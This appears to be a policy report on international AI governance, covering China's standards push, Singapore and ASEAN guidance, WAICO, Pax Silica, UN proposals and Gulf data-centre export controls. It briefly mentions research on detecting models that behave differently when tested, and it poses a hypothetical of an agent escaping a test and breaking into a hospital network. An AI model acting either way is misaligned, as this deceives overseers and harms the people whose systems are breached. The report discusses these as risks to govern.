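Research suggests that China has less influence in standards bodies than either Beijing or its critics claim. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021), which drew on interviews and data about the bodies' members, found that China wanted more influence. It found no cause for concern at the time about unfair influence, because the bodies' procedures were strong enough to prevent it.

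Zhu and colleagues (2025) found more resistance to China than control by it. Standards bodies have become more sceptical of Chinese proposals, and some, such as 3GPP, which writes mobile-phone standards, are much less likely to accept them. This is partly because of the proposals' quality and partly because of politics, since American sanctions for a time made it legally risky for Western firms to cooperate with Huawei. They describe China's AI standardisation as "still stumbling to go global", although they think Washington's harsher treatment of its allies may help Beijing.

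Censorship rules would be hard to export through international working groups. Chinese companies join these groups to sell products, and generative AI companies generally don't share the authorities' interest in social stability. An Alibaba engineer, for example, has little to gain from spending two years persuading German and Japanese experts to accept a list of forbidden topics.

The study relies on 38 Chinese policy documents and an analysis of the AI industry, without interviews, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of who wrote which clause in SC 42's standards. A stronger test would follow each Chinese-led draft from the first version to publication and count how many of the original duties remained.

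China is putting more effort into countries where it meets less resistance. Zhu and colleagues describe a shift towards developing countries through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan* reports growing Chinese influence in Africa and Southeast Asia. It also reports that China led 1,079 international standards across all fields in that period, so AI is a small part of the effort. China's new intergovernmental AI body, WAICO, may give it another way to spread its standards.

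### Singapore makes its tools compatible

Singapore mostly tries to make its guidance fit what larger powers already use. In October 2023 IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches each item in AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, to the corresponding items in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore later published another for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

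AI Verify combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures. The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them.

Suppose a Singaporean start-up sells fraud-detection software to a bank in Chicago and an insurer in Munich. For AI Verify, it documents who can override the software and how often they do so. The bank uses the NIST framework, which also includes documenting human oversight processes, and the insurer wants suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 42001. With the crosswalks, the start-up can see which of its records will work for each customer and which it has yet to create. It would still need an auditor to get the ISO certificate, because completing AI Verify does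 not count as certification.

Singapore has only about six million people, so it makes sense for its AI tests to be compatible with those used abroad. If it invented its own compulsory tests, a foreign developer might decide that the market was too small to justify the trouble. A test that also helps the developer sell in the United States adds much less to the cost of entering that market. Singapore's testing firms will also find more customers if buyers abroad recognise their work.

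The drawback is that Singapore follows more than it leads. The crosswalks make American and international frameworks easier to use in Singapore, but they don't oblige anyone in the United States to use AI Verify. They also mostly cover process, so they don't add a test for dangerous capabilities where the original frameworks lack one.

### The ASEAN guide

Singapore has had more direct influence on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The guide's main advice to companies closely follows the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, from 2020.

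| Point of comparison | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main headings | Internal governance; level of human involvement; operations management; communication with stakeholders | The same four, in the same order |
| Choosing how much human involvement a decision needs | Weigh the probability and severity of harm | The same |
| Options for human involvement | A person in, over or out of the loop | The same |
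| Principles | AI should be human-centric, and decisions explainable, transparent and fair | Seven, including accountability, privacy and robustness |
| Advice to governments | Not its purpose | National and regional recommendations, such as developing talent |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The shared structure is strong evidence of borrowing, because nobody had to divide the subject into those four parts or put them in that order. Some of the other similarities would be weak evidence by themselves. Dozens of governments endorse fairness and transparency, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published similar principles in 2019, and engineers were using the term "human in the loop" long before Singapore did.

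Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information says that Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance. When ASEAN added a guide on generative AI in 2025, it used the nine headings of Singapore's 2024 framework, which include accountability, data, incident reporting and AI for the public good.

ASEAN works by consensus, and its members range from a rich city-state to some of Asia's poorest countries. The guide was probably easy for them to accept because none had to pass a law or hire an inspector. Singapore thus gave the region a shared vocabulary, but the guide is voluntary for companies, as is the Singaporean original.

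### Have Vietnam and Kazakhstan copied China?

Vietnam and Kazakhstan are good places to look for Chinese influence. Both border China, have governments that control politics tightly, and have passed general AI laws, which China itself has not done. Kazakhstan's president signed its law in November 2025. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026.

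Both laws require labels on synthetic content, which makes them look a little like China's 2025 labelling measures. The details point elsewhere.

| Duty | China | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark on synthetic media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that people can see or hear | On most public AI content | Mainly for deepfakes | When content could mislead or imitates real people or events | Yes |
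| Platforms must check posts for hidden labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| General risk levels for AI systems | Not in binding rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political-content test before a chatbot's launch | Yes | No | No | No |

Neither country adopted China's most distinctive requirements, which are the filing system with its content tests and the duty on platforms to look for missing labels. Their laws instead sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. Kazakhstan also bans certain practices, including manipulation and social scoring, and its list closely resembles the EU's.

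The machine-readable marks are weak evidence of who copied whom. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies had been developing a metadata standard for showing where content comes from since 2021, so all four sets of rules could be based on the same industry work. Kazakhstan comes closest to China in requiring both a hidden mark and a noticeable warning, but a legislator worried about deepfakes might easily think of both independently.

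Older internet laws are better evidence of Chinese influence. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, like China's 2016 law, requires companies to store certain data in the country and gives the authorities broad powers over online content. But Russia had already passed a data-storage law in 2014, so China was not the only possible model, and Vietnam's government had its own reasons to want control over Facebook.

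Stronger evidence of copying would be a drafting note that cites the Chinese text, Chinese officials advising the drafters, or a phrase that appears nowhere else. The NIST wording in the ISO draft is evidence of the last kind. No such evidence is known for the AI laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan, so the claim that they copied China is weak. Their resemblance to European law is stronger because it extends to their structure, although South Korea's AI law may have been an intermediate model for Vietnam.

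### The Brussels effect and the Beijing effect

One power's rules can spread to other countries without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to regulate global markets on its own. The EU has many rich consumers and regulators able to enforce strict rules, and companies cannot avoid those rules by moving. If it costs more to make separate products than to make one, companies follow the European rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, those companies then lobby other governments to adopt similar laws, so that their local competitors face the same costs.

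China meets some of these conditions, with a vast market and regulators who enforce their rules. But AI services are easy to split by country. ByteDance runs CapCut abroad and Jianying in China, and a developer can offer a chatbot filed with Chinese regulators in China and a different version in Singapore. Foreign companies can also stay out of China, as OpenAI has. A Chinese rule on what a chatbot may say about the Party therefore gives developers no reason to change a chatbot in Brazil.

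China once tried to use its market to impose a technical standard. In 2003 it planned to require all wireless devices sold in the country to support WAPI, its own security protocol for wireless networks. According to Zhu and colleagues, the United States and others attacked this as a trade barrier, and Wi-Fi became the standard in China as well, though government departments still have to use WAPI.

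Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz proposed the "Beijing effect" in 2021 to describe a different process. They studied the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building digital infrastructure abroad, and argued that China shapes how other countries govern data mainly through the companies that build and run their networks. Those governments often want this because they hope to keep data at home and under their own control. A ministry that buys a Chinese cloud system also gets its default settings for storage, access and monitoring, even if its country never copies a Chinese statute.

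The Beijing effect describes Chinese AI best where foreigners use the technology itself. Developers abroad who build on Chinese open-weight models can inherit the refusals on political topics that companies trained into the models for the domestic market, unless the developers remove them through further training. A Chinese speech rule can therefore spread abroad without the filing process and provincial reviewers that make it enforceable in China.

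The AI laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan fit the de jure Brussels effect only loosely. Legislators there may have found the EU's text a convenient model, without any lobbying from companies that had already adapted to it. Singapore's crosswalks are a small state's way of accepting others' standards and making them easier to meet. The ASEAN guide fits neither theory, because Singapore had no market power and was not selling infrastructure. It had a finished text, officials willing to do the drafting and neighbours who had not yet written their own.

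## How do these states shape international AI organisations and agreements?

China founded an international AI organisation in 2026, while Singapore has worked mainly through research meetings and the United Nations. The Gulf monarchies have joined rival groups. Most documents these governments have signed or sponsored treat safety as a shared goal and leave each country to decide what, if anything, its developers must do.

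### From a speech to 37 signatures

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Before 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

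Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, 355 days after Li's speech, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. China's domestic labelling rules took 352 days to go from draft to legal force, so Chinese diplomats worked at about the same pace as the ministries. Having one government in charge helped. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state".

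| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Tanzania, Sudan |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
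| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's signatories and cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Recent figures put their share of the world's population at about two-fifths, with more than a third of those people in China. None of them belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

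Oman is the only Gulf monarchy on the list. Its government expects to benefit from other members' expertise and gain access to the latest research and technology, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Oman joins Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026).

### What the agreement allows and requires

Three of WAICO's four purposes concern developing AI and making it more widely available. The fourth is to address AI risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people and encouraging open-source development. It can also align members' governance rules and technical standards, which could let China promote its standards outside the international committees.

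A Council makes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. If all 37 signatories ratified the agreement and Kenya proposed a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, at least 25 members would have to attend. The Council would first seek consensus, and if that failed, the proposal would need two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 25 voting, 17 could adopt the test over the objections of China, Russia and six others.

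Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but identifies no clause that sets a penalty for ignoring them. He also worries that the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, because two members would then form a quorum and could make decisions for everyone who joined later.

WAICO's published terms set out its funding sources but give no total budget. Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and a separate one for the least developed countries. The Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided this does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that writes guidelines on its products, if the Council agreed.

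The founding text does not appear to contain a safety duty. None of the provisions Magliveras describes requires a member to test a model, regulate a developer or report an accident. The firmest obligation he describes is to pay the annual contribution. A state must give at least a year's notice to withdraw, and it still owes the contribution if it does. The agreement will bind members as a treaty, but its safety clause names no action that anyone could measure or check.

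### Pax Silica and the American warning

The US government launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate its partners' AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The founding declaration is not binding. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, its signatories include Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, and it aims for prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026.

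"Security" in Pax Silica mostly means protecting supplies and keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. The declaration sets no safety test for AI models, so joining it restrains developers as little as joining WAICO does.

The Gulf monarchies are therefore split. The UAE needs American chips for its data centres, which gives it a strong reason to stay close to the United States. Oman has less at stake in that relationship and probably saw little risk in joining the Chinese body as well.

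In August 2026, the US government reportedly warned that countries joining the Chinese framework could be excluded from the American one. Kazakhstan would be a clear test case, because it signed the WAICO agreement on the first day and also reportedly belongs to Pax Silica. At the Shanghai conference, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If Kazakhstan stays in both groups, other governments will probably treat the warning as negotiable. But if the United States expels it, Pax Silica will lose a mineral-rich member, and the group exists partly to secure minerals.

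### Singapore's invitation

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO. On 9 September, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider engagement with China and other international AI initiatives, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). She added that ASEAN had no common position on either group.

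Seven of ASEAN's eleven members, all except Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, have signed the WAICO agreement. Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, argued that the region's first decisions reflected different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships more than a clear division into camps. Vietnam, which signed two days after the article appeared, fits that view well because its own AI law looks more European than Chinese.

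Teo also said that Singapore had set up a digital programme within the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and that she became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission this year. Singapore seems to want to join as many discussions as possible without letting any one of them define its position.

Singapore loses little by waiting to join WAICO. Membership is open to all states, and the Council can give non-members observer status, according to SESEC. As an observer, Singapore could presumably follow the work on standards without joining, although that might not satisfy the US government.

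### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's most specific contribution on safety is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025. It came out of a meeting held in April alongside a large machine-learning conference in the city. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed.

The contributors were researchers and other experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the meeting, as did people from several national AI safety institutes. Governments did not sign the document, and it does not commit the participants' employers to anything.

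The document divides safety research into three areas:

| Area | Main problem | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Finding out how likely and how severe a harm is | Tests for dangerous abilities, assessment of loss-of-control risk, secure facilities for evaluators |
| Development | Building systems that do what people intend | Specifying goals precisely, training models to resist attack, verifying their behaviour |
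| Control | Monitoring a system after release and stepping in | Oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, ways to shut a system down, tracking AI agents |

The Consensus also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain from sharing results. Aircraft makers compete for orders but still share safety information, because a crash damages confidence in the whole industry. An American and a Chinese developer might similarly share a method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, since neither wants such a model and the method reveals little about how to build a better model.

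This list addresses the gaps in China's filing system and IMDA's frameworks much better than the rules do. But a government can support research into a test for years without requiring anyone to run it. A research list also looks less like a concession than a treaty does, which probably helps explain why people from competing countries could agree on this one within weeks.

### Singapore's proposal at the United Nations

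In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework for AI safeguards in the country's annual statement to the UN General Assembly. CNA reported that he called for common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution.

"Framework" could mean a binding convention. The 1992 UN climate convention set up regular negotiations and left detailed limits to later agreements, which might suit a subject that changes as quickly as AI. "Framework" could also mean a set of non-binding commitments like the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In August, a month before Balakrishnan's speech, Magliveras found no UN discussion of a treaty regulating AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a binding AI convention, but he counted no ratifications.

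Testing standards are the most promising part of the proposal because they could become measurable requirements. Teo's preferred comparison is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and national regulators enforce them. The same system for AI would need national regulators with similar powers over models, and Singapore's own agencies still lack those powers.

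There is some support for this approach in China. Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues report that several people Graylin met at the Shanghai conference told him, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and possibly linked to the UN. However, supporting a standard in conversation is easier than admitting inspectors, and none of these people could commit their government.

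Most governments put capacity building, meaning skills, equipment and institutions, ahead of safety. All UN members were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Among more than 1,500 submissions, governments ranked capacity building first, while most groups outside government ranked safety first. At the meeting, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promoted a Global Fund for AI that would help pay for skills, data and computing power.

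### The Gulf, UNESCO and the Riyadh centre

Saudi Arabia has used UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, as its main platform on AI ethics. In 2023, UNESCO's member states approved the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh as an affiliated centre. Such centres work under UNESCO's name but are legally separate from it, and the host country usually pays most of their costs.

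The Saudi cabinet approved the centre's statute on 4 August 2026, giving it a legal and regulatory framework, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The president of SDAIA, the Saudi AI authority, said SDAIA was working closely with the centre. The centre can do research, train officials and hold meetings, but it cannot inspect companies or order changes to products.

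UNESCO's main AI text is its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted by all 193 member states at the time, including China, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies. The recommendation is not binding, but it is more specific than most ethics documents and states that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Several of the governments that adopted it run some of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, so their support is weak evidence that they share this norm.

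Saudi Arabia also belongs to the Digital Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Riyadh in 2020 and now has 16 member states. In 2022 its members adopted a declaration on using AI for the benefit of people and nations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* names Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia among the signatories. At the organisation's fifth General Assembly, a speaker quoted by Zawya listed "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty" among its achievements.

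A treaty could make the organisation's declarations binding, though its members would first have to agree on the terms. The members include Pakistan, Nigeria and Rwanda, which do little frontier AI development, so a treaty would mostly affect companies that sell AI in their markets. Pakistan and Oman have also signed up to WAICO and could end up with separate AI commitments under each organisation.

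The UN is building its own network of training and research centres. Institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean launched it in Geneva on 5 July, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). A Chinese diplomat welcomed it as a milestone for developing countries. The network's purpose overlaps heavily with WAICO's, and a country with few specialists may struggle to take part in both.

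### What the United States and China wrote down

The US and China, which train most frontier models, are also talking to each other directly. They announced an AI dialogue on 26 September 2026, according to *Waico and China's AI diplomacy* (Milev, 2026). The US government also announced a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.

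Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

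A better precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written account. An unwritten understanding can still be useful if both countries' armed forces act on it. But a later president can more easily deny it, and other governments have no published text to ask the two countries about.

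The incident channel could prove more useful than the statements about control. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network. Without a quick explanation, officials in Washington might mistake the accident for an attack. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard a proposal to base such cooperation on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two sides would share definitions, reporting forms and thresholds for raising the alarm, but would not need the same laws. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

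| Body or agreement | Which of these states take part | Legal force | What it asks on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | China and Oman have signed; Singapore is invited | Treaty, in force after three ratifications | A shared aim |
| Pax Silica | Singapore, Qatar and the UAE | Non-binding | No test for models |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore as host, with Chinese researchers | None | Research priorities |
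| Singapore's UN framework | Singapore | Proposal only | Common rules and testing standards |
| UNESCO recommendation | All of them | Non-binding | Ethical principles and limits on surveillance |
| US-China dialogue | China | No published agreement | An incident channel, with few details |

### Influence without authority, or a voice for poorer states?

Milev argues that WAICO "does not need authority" to shape how the world uses AI. In a collection of expert views from CEIAS (2026), a Central European research institute, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 explains how this could work. An organisation that trains officials, brings governments together and coordinates research gradually influences what participants consider normal practice. Its members can then promote that practice in more powerful forums, including the UN.

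China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year. Shared equally among the other 36 signatories, that would be about 28 places per country each year. This is far too few to create an AI industry, but it could reach most of the officials who write AI policy in a country such as Togo or Laos.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO's main purpose is to set norms. She sees it as a framework for work China was already doing with individual countries, and expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. She thinks WAICO matters most as a way to find partners, gather support for China's positions at the UN and open markets.

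The opposing case is that poorer countries have had little say until now. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at the Shanghai conference. None of the 37 signatories belongs to the OECD, whose AI principles many governments use as a model, but each will have a vote in WAICO's Council. WAICO's emphasis on skills and access also matches what governments asked for in Geneva, so it would be unfair to assume they joined only to please China.

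A country's vote matters less if another member provides the headquarters, the technology and much of the money. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Council's early decisions should help to answer this. The case that other members have a genuine voice will be much stronger if the Council adopts a proposal that China dislikes, or appoints a strong Secretariat from several countries.

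Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions and the supporters are right about what WAICO offers. He recommends that Western governments take part in technical work on evaluation, perhaps as observers, rather than leave it to China. This seems sensible, because a boycott would not stop the training programmes and would leave fewer participants asking for safety tests.

Those tests may be hard to get in any case. WAICO is committed to respecting national sovereignty, so members can easily argue against outside inspection. China is also best placed to teach its own regulators' practices, which are mostly content controls and labels. Blablová argues that WAICO could still make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

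## What decides where large AI data centres are built, and who sets their safety terms?

Developers build large AI data centres where they can get electricity, chips and building permission soonest. AI safety rules have had little visible effect on where they build so far. In the Gulf, the most important conditions come from the US government, which controls exports of the best chips. The published conditions cover who may have the chips and how to keep them from China, but not what a model trained on them may do.

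Hosting data centres is probably the Gulf monarchies' best chance of influencing AI safety, since other governments have little reason to copy guidance that Gulf companies may ignore. The Gulf states want to host frontier compute, meaning data centres with enough advanced chips to train or run frontier models at scale. A host government could in principle make a safety test a condition of supplying electricity.

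### What a developer weighs

Electricity supply is usually the first factor in deciding where to build large AI data centres, because a large site can need as much power as a city and many grids cannot supply that much for years. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid limits could delay about a fifth of planned projects. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* contrasts American grid bottlenecks and permit delays with the Gulf's abundant, cheap energy.

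Whether a data centre gets a construction permit depends partly on local residents. In a Gallup poll that AGSI cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. An absolute monarchy can overrule such objections or approve a project without hearing them.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. Gulf sovereign wealth funds are among the few outside investors that can pay for a whole data-centre campus.

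Chip supply depends on Nvidia and its rivals, and in some countries on a US export licence. Laws also matter, mainly those on data, contracts and the authorities' access to servers.

Large AI data centres often don't need to be near their users. A signal takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from Abu Dhabi to New York and back. That delay could spoil a voice call, but hardly anyone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would notice it. A model in training has no users yet, so a developer can train it almost anywhere with enough power.

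Physical security covers theft as well as bombing, because a spy who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) has stolen the model. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that large data centres have fixed, known addresses, so an adversary can find and damage them.

A developer can also split its work between countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the policy question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. For example, a company might answer Indian users' questions from Abu Dhabi but keep its unreleased model in Texas.

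### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Companies usually describe these projects by their power, which gives a rough estimate of the number of chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and power losses add perhaps a quarter, bringing the total to 2.4 kilowatts per chip. One gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, can therefore run about 410,000 chips.

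A recent Saudi plan implies a lower figure. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that the Saudi company Humain and Nvidia plan to install around 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, or 320,000 chips per gigawatt. Newer chips draw more power, and the 84 megawatts may include room for growth.

A gigawatt runs between 320,000 and 410,000 current chips. That number will fall as newer chips use more power, although each will also do more work.

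### The Abu Dhabi campus, from plan to redesign

G42, an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the developer and the host government are closely linked.

G42 had to distance itself from China first. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. According to War on the Rocks, a national security website, the deal came with an American board seat and governance assurances, and pushed G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei.

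During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

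Construction began that year, but the chips needed American approval. On 19 November 2025, six months after the announcement, the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. At 2.4 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use 85 to 109 megawatts, about half the capacity of the cluster's first 200-megawatt phase.

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

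The war also helped the UAE get chips. On 10 July 2026 the US government allowed G42 to import them without individual licences until April 2027. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying The Wall Street Journal, linked the decision to the UAE's active help in the military campaign. Microsoft and OpenAI, which had waited months for licences to equip their data centres in the country, no longer needed individual licences either.

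In September, sources told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the project. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection against air attack, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and north-east. Three sources said the new design included missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

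The redesign loses some of the campus's advantages. Dispersed sites are harder to destroy in one raid, but each needs its own power, cooling and guards, and a training run spread across several sites needs very fast links between them. Reuters could not establish the effect on cost or timing.

In September, the first 200 megawatts of the campus's planned five gigawatts, or 4%, were not yet running but were due to start before the end of the year. The completed campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

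Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict, according to Combs's *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (2026). Two uncertainties arose in November. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had courted Gulf leaders, fell from power at the company. Trump threatened a large tax on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, though IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that he gave no details and cited no legal authority. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) counts $153 billion of projects in the regional pipeline.

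### Saudi and Qatari plans

Saudi Arabia's plans are larger than the UAE's and further from completion. The government plans more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, said in November 2025 that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain for his company xAI. Together AI, a San Francisco start-up, later made a deal for 250 megawatts of Humain's capacity, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*.

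The table converts the plans into chips at the rates worked out above.

| Plan or approval | Power | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 64,000–82,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 320,000–410,000 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, complete | 5 GW | 1.6–2.1 million |
| Humain's capacity for Together AI | 250 MW | 80,000–103,000 |
| Saudi national plan | 14 GW | 4.5–5.8 million |
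| US approval for Humain, November 2025 | 85–109 MW | 35,000 |

The Saudi approval covers less than 1% of the chips the national plan would need. The July rule applies only to the UAE, so Saudi buyers still have to get licences. The 27,000 chips that Humain and Nvidia plan to install from late 2026 would fit within the existing approval, but anything close to 14 gigawatts would require many more American decisions. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) predicts that the UAE rule will be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf states.

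Qatar started later. In December 2025 Qai, its sovereign wealth fund's new AI company, announced a $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield. The United States requires licences for chip exports to Qatar, and no allowance like Saudi Arabia's is publicly known.

### Who may have the chips

The United States sorts countries into groups for export purposes. Before July, the UAE was in a group that Washington watches because of missile technology, and the best AI chips need a licence to go there. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moves the UAE into a favoured group. That move alone would have exempted every chip buyer in the country from the licence requirement, so the rule keeps the requirement and lists the exceptions.

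Those exceptions are UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors.

A private hospital group in Dubai that wanted 2,000 chips would not be on the list. It could apply for an ordinary licence or ask to join the list. The commerce secretary should decide on a request to join within 30 days, considering American interests and the applicant's record of compliance. The group could also rent computing time from G42, as most Emirati organisations probably will.

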